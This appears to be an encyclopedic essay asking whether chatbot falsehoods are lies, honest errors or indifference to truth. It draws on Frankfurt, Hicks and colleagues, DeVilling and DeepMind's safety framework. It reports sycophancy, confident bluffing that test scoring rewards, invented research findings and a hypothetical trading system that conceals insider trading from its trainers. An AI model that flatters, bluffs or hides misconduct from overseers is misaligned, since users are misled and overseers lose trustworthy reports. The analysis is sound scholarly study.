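# Indifference to truth as a third category between AI lying and honest AI error

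## Lies, honest mistakes and speech that ignores the truth

A speaker is indifferent to truth when he would have made the same statement whatever he believed about its truth. In *On Bullshit* (2005, first published in 1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech bullshit and argued that it differs from lying. Philosophers and AI researchers have since applied his term to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can produce fluent false statements on almost any subject. They disagree about whether the term fits. This matters because safety researchers and courts classify harmful conduct largely by what the agent knew, and a statement made without regard to its truth is hard to classify that way.

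In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author and a researcher at OpenAI. They asked for a day and a month, and only if the model knew them. On three separate tries the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

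In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change, held with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. As he describes in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Claude wrote that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study did not look at memory, and the figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth adds that invented references have almost vanished from his own use of these tools since then, and that he now mostly sees summaries that claim more than a real source supports.

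Whether these systems lied, made an honest mistake, or did neither depends on how one defines a lie. Philosophers have no agreed definition, but this section uses the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives as traditional: to lie is to make a statement that one believes is false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, a prisoner under interrogation lies to his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, when he thinks the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker makes because he believes it. Someone who announces that the enemy has weapons of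 mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied if there are none.

Neither definition fits the birthday answers well. Calling them lies implies that DeepSeek-V3 believed each date was false and meant the user to accept it, and nothing in the exchange points to such an intention. Whether it believed the dates were false is harder to settle. Someone who picks a date at random can work out that the odds are 364 to 1 against it, and so in a sense believes it is false, but they are not leading the hearer away from a date they think is true. Calling the answers honest mistakes implies that the model believed the birthday was 3 July, then 15 June, then New Year's Day. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so some variation between tries proves little, but a model with one date firmly stored would have returned that date most of the time.

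### Frankfurt's essay

Frankfurt begins with the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug as a deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts or feelings that falls short of lying. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants his listeners to think of him as a patriot. He is not trying to give them false beliefs about American history, and he hardly cares what they think about it.

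Frankfurt finds Black's definition close but inaccurate, and he looks for a better one in an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who taught Wittgenstein Russian in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out when he called. She told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered, in disgust, that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that the conversation went quite like this and thinks Wittgenstein may have been joking, but he takes the report at face value to ask what Wittgenstein's objection could have been.

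Pascal's fault, as Frankfurt reconstructs the complaint, is "that she is not even trying." She offers what looks like a description of her condition, more specific than plain "bad", but takes no interest in whether the specific part is correct. She did not lie, because she did feel unwell. Nor did she make a mistake, even a careless one, because a careless person is still trying to get something right. Her statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor, as a lie must, on a belief that it is untrue. Frankfurt himself calls this indifference to how things are the essence of bullshit.

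For Frankfurt, an honest speaker reports the facts as he understands them. A liar tries to lead others away from those facts, so he has to think he knows the truth, and he must design a good lie around the truth it replaces. Frankfurt describes the two as playing on opposite sides of the same game, which the bullshitter has left. The bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, and the facts matter to him only so far as they affect his chances of getting away with it. This gives him more freedom than the liar, who inserts one falsehood into a set of beliefs and must fit it to the truths around it. The bullshitter will invent the context as well. Claude's summary of Illingworth's paper was similarly loose, with an invented finding, a precise percentage and a publication date that was off by one year.

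Bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is defective because of how it was made. This matters for chatbots because most of what they say on familiar subjects is true. If their fault is indifference to truth, it may be behind correct answers as much as wrong ones, and counting errors will not reveal it.

In his 2005 New Republic review of *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear suggests a way to test for indifference to truth, which is to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing had it been false. His example is Bill Clinton's claim that he had smoked marijuana but did not inhale. Lear thinks the claim was probably true but still bullshit, because Clinton would have made it either way. However, an honest person who is mistaken also says the same thing when it is false, so the test should vary what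 the speaker believes, in imagination or in an experiment. An honest speaker would stop making a claim if he stopped believing it, and a liar makes a claim because he believes it is false. A speaker who is indifferent to the truth would say the same thing whatever he believed.

Frankfurt's best-known claim is that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are, because of what it does to the speaker. A liar has to keep track of how things are, so he can still tell the truth when he chooses. Someone who constantly asserts whatever suits him may lose the habit of attending to how things are. Frankfurt offers no evidence for this psychological claim beyond common observation. The claim also does not imply that a given piece of bullshit harms its hearer more than a given lie would, since a well-made lie reliably misleads and a careless statement may turn out true. Lear complains that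 Frankfurt never explains why a hearer should mind the indifference behind a true statement. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), an essay on the book's 20th-anniversary edition, offers one answer by reading Frankfurt as implying that when bullshit is true, it is true only by luck. A hearer who has been lucky once has no reason to trust the next statement, and usually cannot tell that luck was involved.

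### Two conditions in one essay

In the passage on Pascal, Frankfurt treats a statement as bullshit if the speaker lacks concern with whether it is true. Later in the book, he identifies something the speaker does. The bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic" is that he misrepresents what he is up to, hiding from his audience that he aims neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. Frankfurt describes this misrepresentation as an attempt to deceive.

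Frankfurt's account requires both pretence and indifference to truth, but Maes and Schaubroeck object in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit* that his own leading example has only the second. Pascal hid nothing and was not trying to make Wittgenstein believe that she was an authority on injured dogs. Frankfurt might reply that only Wittgenstein took her remark for bullshit, a reaction Frankfurt calls absurdly intolerant. Maes and Schaubroeck answer that even Wittgenstein was objecting to her carelessness with the facts, not accusing her of fakery. They add the case of a politician who tires of pretending and talks openly without the least regard for truth. His audience would still cry "Bullshit!", but if bullshit requires pretence, they would be wrong.

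Frankfurt's reason for wanting the positive condition emerges in his discussion of bull sessions, informal conversations, typically about religion, politics or sex, in which people try out opinions to hear how they sound. The participants speak without much concern for truth, but everyone present understands this, and Frankfurt concludes that their talk resembles bullshit but isn't, because nobody pretends to mean it. One could try to reconcile his two conditions by arguing that when hearers expect a speaker to aim at the truth, a flat assertion presents him as doing so, and an indifferent speaker therefore misrepresents himself merely by asserting. This works for the orator but is less convincing for Pascal, whose remark almost anyone but Wittgenstein would have heard as a figure of speech. It also weakens the word "attempt", since a speaker can give a false impression of his aims without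 trying to.

For human speakers, the difference between the negative and positive conditions is mostly a matter of definition, because people who do not care about the truth of what they say usually have some motive for hiding it. The difference matters much more for chatbots. A program can meet the negative condition by lacking a concern with truth, and a program without any attitudes would seem to meet it automatically. The positive condition requires an intention to mislead, which many philosophers would refuse to ascribe to software. Later writers call the two versions soft bullshit and hard bullshit, respectively.

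### Ignored belief and absent belief

Frankfurt's essay does not separate two kinds of speaker who can be indifferent to truth in his sense. The first has a belief about the matter but does not use it, which can be called ignored belief. Maes and Schaubroeck borrow an everyday example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who notes that he might well say "How nice to see you" to the last person he wanted to see. He knows how he feels, but his words do not depend on it. Convention makes this harmless, since nobody takes the phrase as a report. The case is worse without such a convention, as when a used-car dealer has read the mechanic's notes on every vehicle and tells every buyer that the engine is sound, whether or not it is. When he knows the engine is failing, his statement also looks much like a lie, and later philosophers have pressed this difficulty for Frankfurt's contrast between lying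 and indifference to truth.

In cases of absent belief, the speaker has formed no view and asserts something anyway. For example, a visitor on his first day in a town is asked the way to the station and confidently points left because he is embarrassed to say he has no idea. Pascal is another example, at least in what she says about how a dog feels. Frankfurt thinks such assertions are unavoidable wherever circumstances require people to talk about things they do not know, and he blames some of them on the conviction that a citizen ought to have an opinion on everything.

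A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask again when the speaker has no stake in the answer. The dealer, over a drink with a colleague, will describe the engine accurately, because he knows the fact his customer needs. The visitor still can't say anything reliable about the station, though he can admit that he was guessing. With people, one seldom gets the chance to ask again. Petter Naessan, in his 2005 review *On Bullshit by Harry Frankfurt*, points out that on Frankfurt's account bullshit has no distinctive form or meaning, and he doubts that anyone can accurately know a speaker's regard for truth. A chatbot is easier to study in this respect, because a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times under different conditions.

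Chatbots seem to show both patterns. The three birthdays look like a case of absent belief. A model would seem to ignore a belief if it answered a factual question correctly when asked neutrally, then endorsed a wrong answer once the user said they preferred it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear regardless of the facts.

### How developers build a chatbot

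Both patterns plausibly come from training, which runs in stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue a text in a plausible way. The next stage is preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model usually learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that would rate highly. More recently, developers have added training on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems and programming tasks, in which the model receives a reward when an automatic check confirms its answer.

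The stages of training reward different things. Prediction rewards likeness to existing text, and because much of what people write is true, the model learns a great deal of truth. But Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that even a base model trained on error-free text would produce some falsehoods, above all about arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the base model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. Preference training rewards what raters like, and raters may like a confident or agreeable answer. It can also reduce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Only the training on checkable answers rewards correctness directly, and it covers only the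 questions for which somebody can build a checker.

Checking answers can still encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare chatbots to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from a guess and none from "I don't know", so guessing is better however small *p* is, and even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would help only when *p* was above 1/2. Most of the tests developers use to compare models are scored like the exam, and Kalai and colleagues think this is largely why confident guesses survive the later stages of training. They call such answers bluffs. Frankfurt also thought bullshit was closer to bluffing than to lying, and the exam is a fair example of his point about people who have to speak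 about things they don't know. It is less clear whether the comparison extends to chatbots, because a student knows he is bluffing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a plan by Google DeepMind researchers for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. It distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. Indifference to truth seems to fall between the two, because a system that ignores its beliefs, or has none, neither chooses a falsehood because it is false nor believes it.

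## The case for a third category

The best-known argument that chatbot output is neither lie nor error comes from three University of Glasgow philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, in a 2024 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They argue that everything ChatGPT writes, true or false, is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and they are confident that this holds even if ChatGPT has no mind. They also argue, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may be trying to mislead people about what it is doing.

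### How the models work, on this account

Hicks and colleagues begin by describing how a language model generates text, a process in which no step compares the text with the facts. The model gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that places it near words that occur in similar contexts. It computes another vector for the text so far and uses these vectors to estimate how likely each possible next word is. It picks one of the more likely words, but not always the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Raising the temperature makes the writing more varied and falsehoods more common.

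"ChatGPT is Bullshit" concludes that the system's aim, if it has one, is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. The paper cites a lawyer who relied on ChatGPT for a brief in 2023 and found that most of the cases in it did not exist. It also cites a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence for what it had written about biology. ChatGPT supplied five references from the early 2000s, but none of the papers existed, and the database numbers beside them belonged to unrelated articles. If the system aims only to produce humanlike text, we would expect false answers in the correct form, like these. But a system that tried to recall a reference and failed might produce the same list, so the examples illustrate the account but do not prove it.

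Hicks and colleagues doubt that access to a reliable database would solve the problem. Training a model on the database only changes which words are likely. A model that consults the database while it answers still predicts words to write its query and to turn the result into prose, so it can ask for the wrong thing or garble the reply. As evidence, Hicks and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, often struggled to put a problem into a form that the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha could use.

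This account moves quickly from what developers train a model to do to what the model ends up doing. A model can better predict the last line of a worked sum if it can do the sum, so training on prediction might produce a model that works out answers. Hicks and colleagues grant that true sentences are probably more likely continuations than false ones, but they treat the resulting accuracy as a by-product, like the truths a human bullshitter includes to be convincing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a continuing philosophical dispute between those who credit the models with human-like capacities and those who attribute their performance to shallow pattern matching.

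### Why "lie" and "hallucination" both misfire

Hicks and colleagues use the traditional definition of lying and agree with Frankfurt that a liar has to keep track of the truth. In their view, ChatGPT does not keep track of it. When it cites an invented court case, it isn't hiding the real ones.

Companies and journalists usually call such output "hallucination". The word sounds more innocent than "lie", but Hicks and colleagues think it also credits the system with a concern for truth that it lacks. In their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they explain why with the dagger that Macbeth sees floating towards him. Macbeth's sight normally shows him what is in front of him, and he hallucinates when it fails. ChatGPT perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same steps as true ones, so on their view nothing has broken down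 when it gets something wrong.

Hicks and colleagues object in the same way to "confabulation", which the technology journalist Benj Edwards had proposed as a replacement for "hallucination". A person confabulates when the brain fills a gap in memory with an invention, without any wish to deceive. Applied to a chatbot, the word suggests that the chatbot usually reports what it remembers and invents only when memory fails. Hicks and colleagues think it is predicting words in both cases. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, agree with them about "hallucination" and "confabulation" but also reject "bullshit".

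The argument relies heavily on the observation that true and false sentences come from one process, but that isn't enough to show indifference to truth. People's honest mistakes also come from the processes that give them their correct beliefs. Someone who misremembers a phone number uses the same memory that gets other numbers right, and nobody concludes that he doesn't care about getting them right. To show indifference, Hicks and colleagues need a further claim about what the process is for, and they base it on design. They could say that human memory serves to retain facts, whereas developers built ChatGPT to sound right.

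### Soft bullshit

Hicks and colleagues use Frankfurt's two conditions, indifference to truth and pretence, to define a general category of bullshit and two kinds within it. Bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit does not. A Language Log post that shares the paper's title, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, introduces the argument with Frankfurt's passage on the bullshitter's attempt to deceive. That passage describes hard bullshit, but the claim Hicks and colleagues are most confident about does not depend on it.

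Hicks and colleagues give several reasons why bullshit need not involve deceit. One is Pascal's remark about the dog, which Maes and Schaubroeck also appeal to. Another is advertising, which Frankfurt counts among the purest examples of bullshit, although an advertiser who hints that Marlboro smokers are as brave as cowboys does not expect anyone to think he believes it. Frankfurt also warned that indifference to truth weakens the respect for facts on which civilised life depends, and Hicks and colleagues point out that someone who talks for the sake of talking does this damage too, even without hiding anything. The general category is also useful in practice, because a hearer can often tell that a speaker does not care about the truth without knowing what the speaker is after.

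They then argue that ChatGPT meets the definition whether or not it has a mind. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it has intentions, its design suggests what they are. Its developers built it to continue a text convincingly, so it intends to convince, and any accuracy is incidental.

Hicks and colleagues raise the objection that the half of the argument that assumes no intentions would also apply to a rock. A rock does not intend to convey truths, but it would be absurd to call it a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or even a book, produces its own text, that this text reads as a series of statements, and that its design makes those statements persuasive. The reply assumes that the sentences mean something, which they describe as widely agreed. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language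 Models are Meaningless* because they think literal meaning requires intentions that the models cannot plausibly have. Hicks and colleagues anticipate this sort of doubt in a footnote and suggest that people could still talk about the output as if it made claims.

A pocket calculator is a harder test case than a rock because it displays answers that people read as claims. It has no intentions, so it does not intend to convey truths. Yet nobody would call its answer of 56 to 7 × 8 bullshit, presumably because the manufacturer built it to get arithmetic right. If that is the reason, a machine's lack of concern for truth is not enough to make its output bullshit, and its makers' purpose matters even if it has no mind. The test of imagining a change in the speaker's beliefs does not help here, since a calculator has no beliefs to change. Both halves of the argument for soft bullshit rest on design,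 although Hicks and colleagues present only one of them that way.

### Hard bullshit

To show that ChatGPT's output is hard bullshit, Hicks and colleagues need someone or something that intends to mislead. They first consider the program's users. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay does not much care whether it is true and wants the teacher to believe that an attentive person wrote it. Frankfurt held that bullshit remains bullshit when someone else repeats it, as long as it began with a person who did not care about its truth. But when a student fills an essay with grand words from a thesaurus, the thesaurus is not a bullshitter, even if the essay is bullshit. ChatGPT contributes far more than a thesaurus because it also composes the claims. Hicks and colleagues place it somewhere between a tool and a bullshitting person, and call it a bullshit machine.

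The student is a convenient example because he intends to mislead. Many people who ask a chatbot a question want to know the answer and would be dismayed to learn that it was invented. If there is any intention to mislead in those conversations, it does not come from the user.

Hicks and colleagues look for an intention in ChatGPT itself. They say training resembles artificial selection, because developers keep adjusting the system towards the output they want, much as a breeder chooses which animals to breed. Some philosophers trace the intentions of humans and animals to functions that arose through selection. If they are right, ChatGPT's function of imitating human speech may amount to an intention to pass for a speaker with beliefs and aims.

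Hicks and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and wants. They argue that assuming ChatGPT wants to tell the truth leads to bad predictions, while assuming it wants to seem like a person gives a better idea of when it will go wrong. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation of the paper, Humphries says he does not believe that the models are approaching general intelligence. If they were, he thinks matters would be worse, because the models would then really intend to deceive us.

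The charge that ChatGPT pretends to be a person is odd, since people who open a program called ChatGPT know what it is. A more plausible charge would be that its answers read like attempts to inform when they are not. That is closer to what Frankfurt had in mind, and it returns the argument to what developers train the models to do. Dennett's method can also give different results for different tasks. On a mathematical problem of the sort developers now use in training, assuming that a chatbot is trying to get the right answer probably predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it wants to sound human.

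### What the choice of word affects

In Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues give three reasons for caring which word people use. A misleading word gives the public a wrong idea of how the technology works. A word from human psychology encourages people to see a mind in the program, as when a Google employee became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. And if people treat the program as an agent, they may stop blaming the programmers and users when something goes wrong. This last reason is in tension with their argument about hard bullshit, which attributes an intention to deceive to the program itself. They use both "bullshit machine" and "bullshitter", but the first term fits their concern about blame better.

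The academic paper adds a practical reason. If a chatbot hallucinates, the natural remedy is to connect it to real sources, but Hicks and colleagues say this had brought little success. Their evidence dates from 2023. Illingworth's experience with Claude in 2026 is mixed. He now finds almost no invented references, which suggests that something has improved, though one user's impression cannot identify the cause. He still finds overstated summaries, however, which Hicks and colleagues would predict from a system that uses its sources to be convincing.

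### Indifferent designers

A year before the Glasgow paper, the biologists Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington and Brandon Ogbunu of Yale reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in an opinion article for Undark, *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). They argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" both wrongly imply a malfunction. When ChatGPT states that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, they say, it is working as designed, by giving a plausible response and guessing when its training data run out.

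Bergstrom and Ogbunu accept that bullshitting seems to require an intent that software does not have, but they answer that the intent can be someone else's. On their view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency of their output." This view avoids any claim about what goes on inside the model, and it blames people, as Hicks and colleagues also want to do.

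Bergstrom and Ogbunu's definition also makes the classification of a statement depend on the history of the company that built the chatbot. Suppose two firms release chatbots that behave identically, but one firm never thought about accuracy and the other worked hard at it and failed. Under the definition, only the first firm's chatbot produces bullshit, even though users can't tell the two chatbots apart. "Without taking care" is also a looser standard than Frankfurt's. A designer who wants a truthful product but takes too little trouble over it is negligent, but may not be indifferent to truth.

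### Indifferent rewards

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) attributes AI models' indifference to truth to preference training. DeVilling argues that raters favour full, polished and confident answers, and mark down answers that refuse or admit doubt. The model therefore learns to satisfy people, and truth "carries no gradient". A gradient is the direction in which training pushes the model's internal numbers, so if an answer's reward does not change with its truth, nothing pushes the model towards true answers. DeVilling thinks such a reward is enough for bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even without a bullshitter who has thoughts or motives.

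His examples are weaker than his argument. In one, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3.47 pm. When the user pointed out that it had no access to live data, it apologised and agreed that it should not have named a time. DeVilling takes this to show that the chatbot is honest only under challenge. But a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would agree whether or not the challenge was justified, so the apology is poor evidence that the system had registered that it did not know the time. In another example, a user asked for code that used a "hypothetical" library, and the chatbot supplied some and added a claim about the library's speed. The added claim was unwarranted, but the user had asked the chatbot to make something up.

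DeVilling acknowledges having no experiments. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers better support for the link. It reports that preference training increased every kind of bullshit measured, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. That result describes the training's effect on particular models and does not show that truth had no influence on the reward.

He also separates two things that researchers often run together. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right on about 70% of the questions where its internal confidence is 70%. It is humble, in DeVilling's sense, if its wording conveys that confidence to the reader. To capture the difference he proposes a ratio:

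Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

The numerator is the expected force of an assertion, judged by features such as hedges and qualifiers, and the denominator is how well evidence supports it. A value near 1 means the wording fits the evidence, and a value far above 1 means it overclaims. DeVilling concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the denominator. Even if someone found one, the ratio would detect only overconfidence. Honest people can be overconfident too, so showing indifference would take something more.

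### Training that rewards the truth

Raters do mark down falsehoods that they notice, so truth has some influence on the reward. How much depends on how often they notice. Suppose that a confident answer earns *b* points more than "I don't know", that a falsehood costs *c* points if the rater catches it, and that the rater catches a fraction *d* of falsehoods. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then gains on average from answering confidently when

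*p* > 1 − *b* / (*cd*)

Suppose the reward for sounding confident, *b*, is 1 and the penalty for a caught falsehood, *c*, is 4. If raters catch every falsehood, confidence raises the model's expected reward only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. If they catch 30% of falsehoods, the threshold falls to about 17%. If they catch 20%, confidence raises the expected reward even for a wild guess. These figures are invented, but they show why preference training might produce truthful answers on everyday subjects and bluffing on obscure ones, where raters catch fewer falsehoods.

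This corrects DeVilling's claim and in one respect helps his case. Under such a reward, facts matter only to the extent that someone might catch the falsehood, which is almost exactly how Frankfurt describes the bullshitter's interest in them. However, children also learn to tell the truth partly by being caught lying, and many come to care about truth for its own sake, so the reward that shaped a speaker does not settle whether the speaker cares about truth. DeVilling's own sources also suggest that the reward can be changed. He mentions that Anthropic includes truthfulness among the principles it trains on, and that explicitly rewarding "I don't know" in training makes models more truthful, though people find them somewhat less helpful.

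Training on checkable answers is a more serious problem for the argument from design. A plausible wrong answer gets no reward under an automatic check. A model cannot pass thousands of varied problems by sounding right, so the training favours whatever internal steps lead to right answers. Here developers do design for accuracy, so it is false that they design only for convincing text.

Hicks and colleagues anticipated something like this. They mention OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step, which they thought expensive and unlikely to solve the whole problem. They also wondered whether the result would still be a large language model or some broader form of AI. So they could say that their argument was only ever about systems that predict text. But then it would no longer cover the chatbots that most people now use, which have also been through the newer training.

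Defenders of the soft bullshit charge have to limit it. On problems like those in the checked training, a chatbot is like a calculator. If it has no intentions, its makers still built that part of it to be right, and if it has intentions, getting the right answer is a reasonable guess at what they are. The charge fails there. It holds up better for birthdays, summaries of papers and personal advice, where automatic checks are unavailable or rarely used. Hicks and colleagues wanted to claim that ChatGPT bullshits all the time, even when it is right, and that claim no longer holds given the newer training. They could still make the narrower claim that some answers are bullshit and others are not, depending on the subject and how the model produced them.

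Design alone doesn't settle how far the effects of checked training spread. A model that has learned to work carefully through equations may be just as careful with a question about a poetry workshop. It may equally bring a habit of always answering, because tests that give no credit for a blank reward guessing. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, notes that newer models had improved at many tasks, but that research had also found models increasingly willing to answer questions they get wrong. That fits the second possibility, but he wrote in March 2025, and developers have changed their methods since.

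Bergstrom and Ogbunu's version still holds, but as a matter of degree. A company that pays for checkers takes care over truth in the areas they cover, but it may take much less care elsewhere. Undark's readers in 2023 could reasonably apply one verdict to the whole product, but a reader today would have to ask which part of the training shaped a given answer.

DeVilling's argument holds up best where it concerns wording. An automatic check usually scores whether an answer is correct and ignores how confidently the model stated it, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as knowledge. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of fifty trivia questions and gets thirty-five right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it states all fifty answers flatly, so the user cannot tell them from answers it is certain of. A checker would award it thirty-five points and would have given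 it nothing extra for admitting doubt. This is indifference of the ignored-belief kind, because the model's accurate estimate of its own chance of error never affects what it tells the user. DeVilling says that such a model knows, in a functional sense, that it does not know. If so, its confident answers are no longer obviously outside the category of knowing falsehood.

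## The case that indifference counts as knowing

Google DeepMind's scheme counts more harm as knowing than its short definitions suggest, because it uses "know" in an unusually wide sense. In a footnote, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something" and explains that the short definition was chosen for simplicity. In this sense, a system can know the reason for its output even if it could not state that reason. A chatbot that flatters its user might then be acting knowingly. If so, any harm it did would be misalignment, and indifference to truth would not need its own category.

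### What it takes to know

The researchers group risks by what developers could do about them. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among many people and systems, with no single culprit. In misalignment and mistakes, the harm comes from the AI system itself. The researchers' example of misalignment is a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it knows they are wrong. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In a diagram, they name an adversarial AI as the main driver of misalignment and the complexity of the real world as the main driver of mistakes. A chatbot that praises a bad essay because the writer seems proud of it is hardly an adversary, and the complexity of the world did not mislead it.

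Their precise definition depends on the cause of the harm instead of on knowledge. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so it must be in the system or its training, while an extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. Intrinsic reasons include faulty training inputs, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, and flawed beliefs or goals that arise in some other way.

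The words "in principle" matter because a model may be unable to describe the factor. In that case, the DeepMind researchers would use a probe. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect many texts for which they know the answer to some question, such as whether the user is angry, and record the activations each text produces. They then train a small separate program to recover the answer from the activations. If the program also succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information. The DeepMind researchers would then count the factor as known even if the model never mentioned it, and they compare this to an unconscious bias that affects what a person says. However, a successful probe does not show that the model used the information. To establish that a factor was the reason for an output, someone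 would also have to change the factor and see whether the output changed.

### The researchers' own examples

Their simplest example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not told the system. Nothing in the conversation points to the funeral, so no probe could find it in the activations. The reason for the harm is extrinsic, and the joke is a mistake. The verdict would probably change if the user had mentioned that he was waiting for the service to begin. The activations would then probably carry that fact, and a system that told the joke anyway would be disregarding something it knew.

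The researchers classify biased loan decisions as misalignment. Automated systems have rejected a disproportionate number of minority applicants, and the researchers suggest that part of the model may change its assessment based on an applicant's protected status, such as race. A probe could find that factor, which the designers would not endorse. The system can count as misaligned without any notion that it is discriminating or that discrimination is wrong, because the researchers' footnote includes biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

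They also classify sycophancy as misalignment, citing an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which a user asked a chatbot to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The chatbot's assessment matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. If each argument came up twice, once from a user who liked it and once from a user who disliked it, a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would give the same verdict both times and so agree with half of the users. To reach 80%, a chatbot would have to switch its verdict to suit the user on at least 60% of the arguments.

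The researchers suggest two reasons for this behaviour. Raters may have favoured answers that matched their own views during training, and a part of the model may infer how the user feels, which then influences its assessment. They add, "Model is not evaluating whether or not the argument is correct." This closely resembles Frankfurt's complaint that Pascal took no interest in whether her description was right. The researchers are describing indifference to truth, and they classify it as knowing harm.

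That sentence is a hypothesis about the model, and the experiment does not test it. It fits absent belief better than ignored belief, since a model that never evaluates the argument has no view of it to ignore. The classification is the same either way, because the model's answer follows the user's opinion and a probe could find that opinion in the model.

### Why the wide sense is attractive

The definition of indifference supports this reading. If a speaker's belief about the truth did not determine what he said, something else must have. For a chatbot, this is usually something it has detected in the conversation, such as the user's mood, or a habit from training, such as always giving an answer. Both are intrinsic reasons, and few developers would endorse either as grounds for telling a user that a contract is sound. A harmful indifferent statement will therefore normally meet the conditions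 for misalignment.

The grouping also has a practical advantage. The researchers argue that examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned on a given input, whereas assessing mistakes requires examining the circumstances in which people use it. Sycophancy fits their account of misalignment because an investigator can submit the same argument with praise and then with criticism attached, and compare the answers, without knowing whether the argument is good. By contrast, an investigator would have to know the state of the transmission line to discover that the power-grid agent was wrong.

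The researchers base a safety method they call informed oversight on this difference. If an overseer knows everything the system knew when it produced an output, including any heuristics it picked up in training, and correctly approves the output on that basis, the overseer can rule out misalignment. An overseer who saw that a chatbot praised an essay because the writer was evidently proud of it could reject the praise without reading the essay.

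A narrower sense of "know" would also let developers make a system innocent by training away its awareness of wrongdoing. In another of the researchers' examples, a system trades shares and is rewarded for making money and penalised when its trainers catch it trading on inside information. Training may then favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. If misalignment required awareness of wrongdoing, the same trades would then count as a mistake instead of misconduct. The same could happen with flattery. A chatbot rewarded for agreeing doesn't need its own opinion of the argument, and training might leave it without one. It would be strange to excuse this chatbot but blame one that still had an opinion and suppressed it. Courts sometimes reason similarly when they treat recklessness like knowledge.

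### Knowing the reason and knowing the harm

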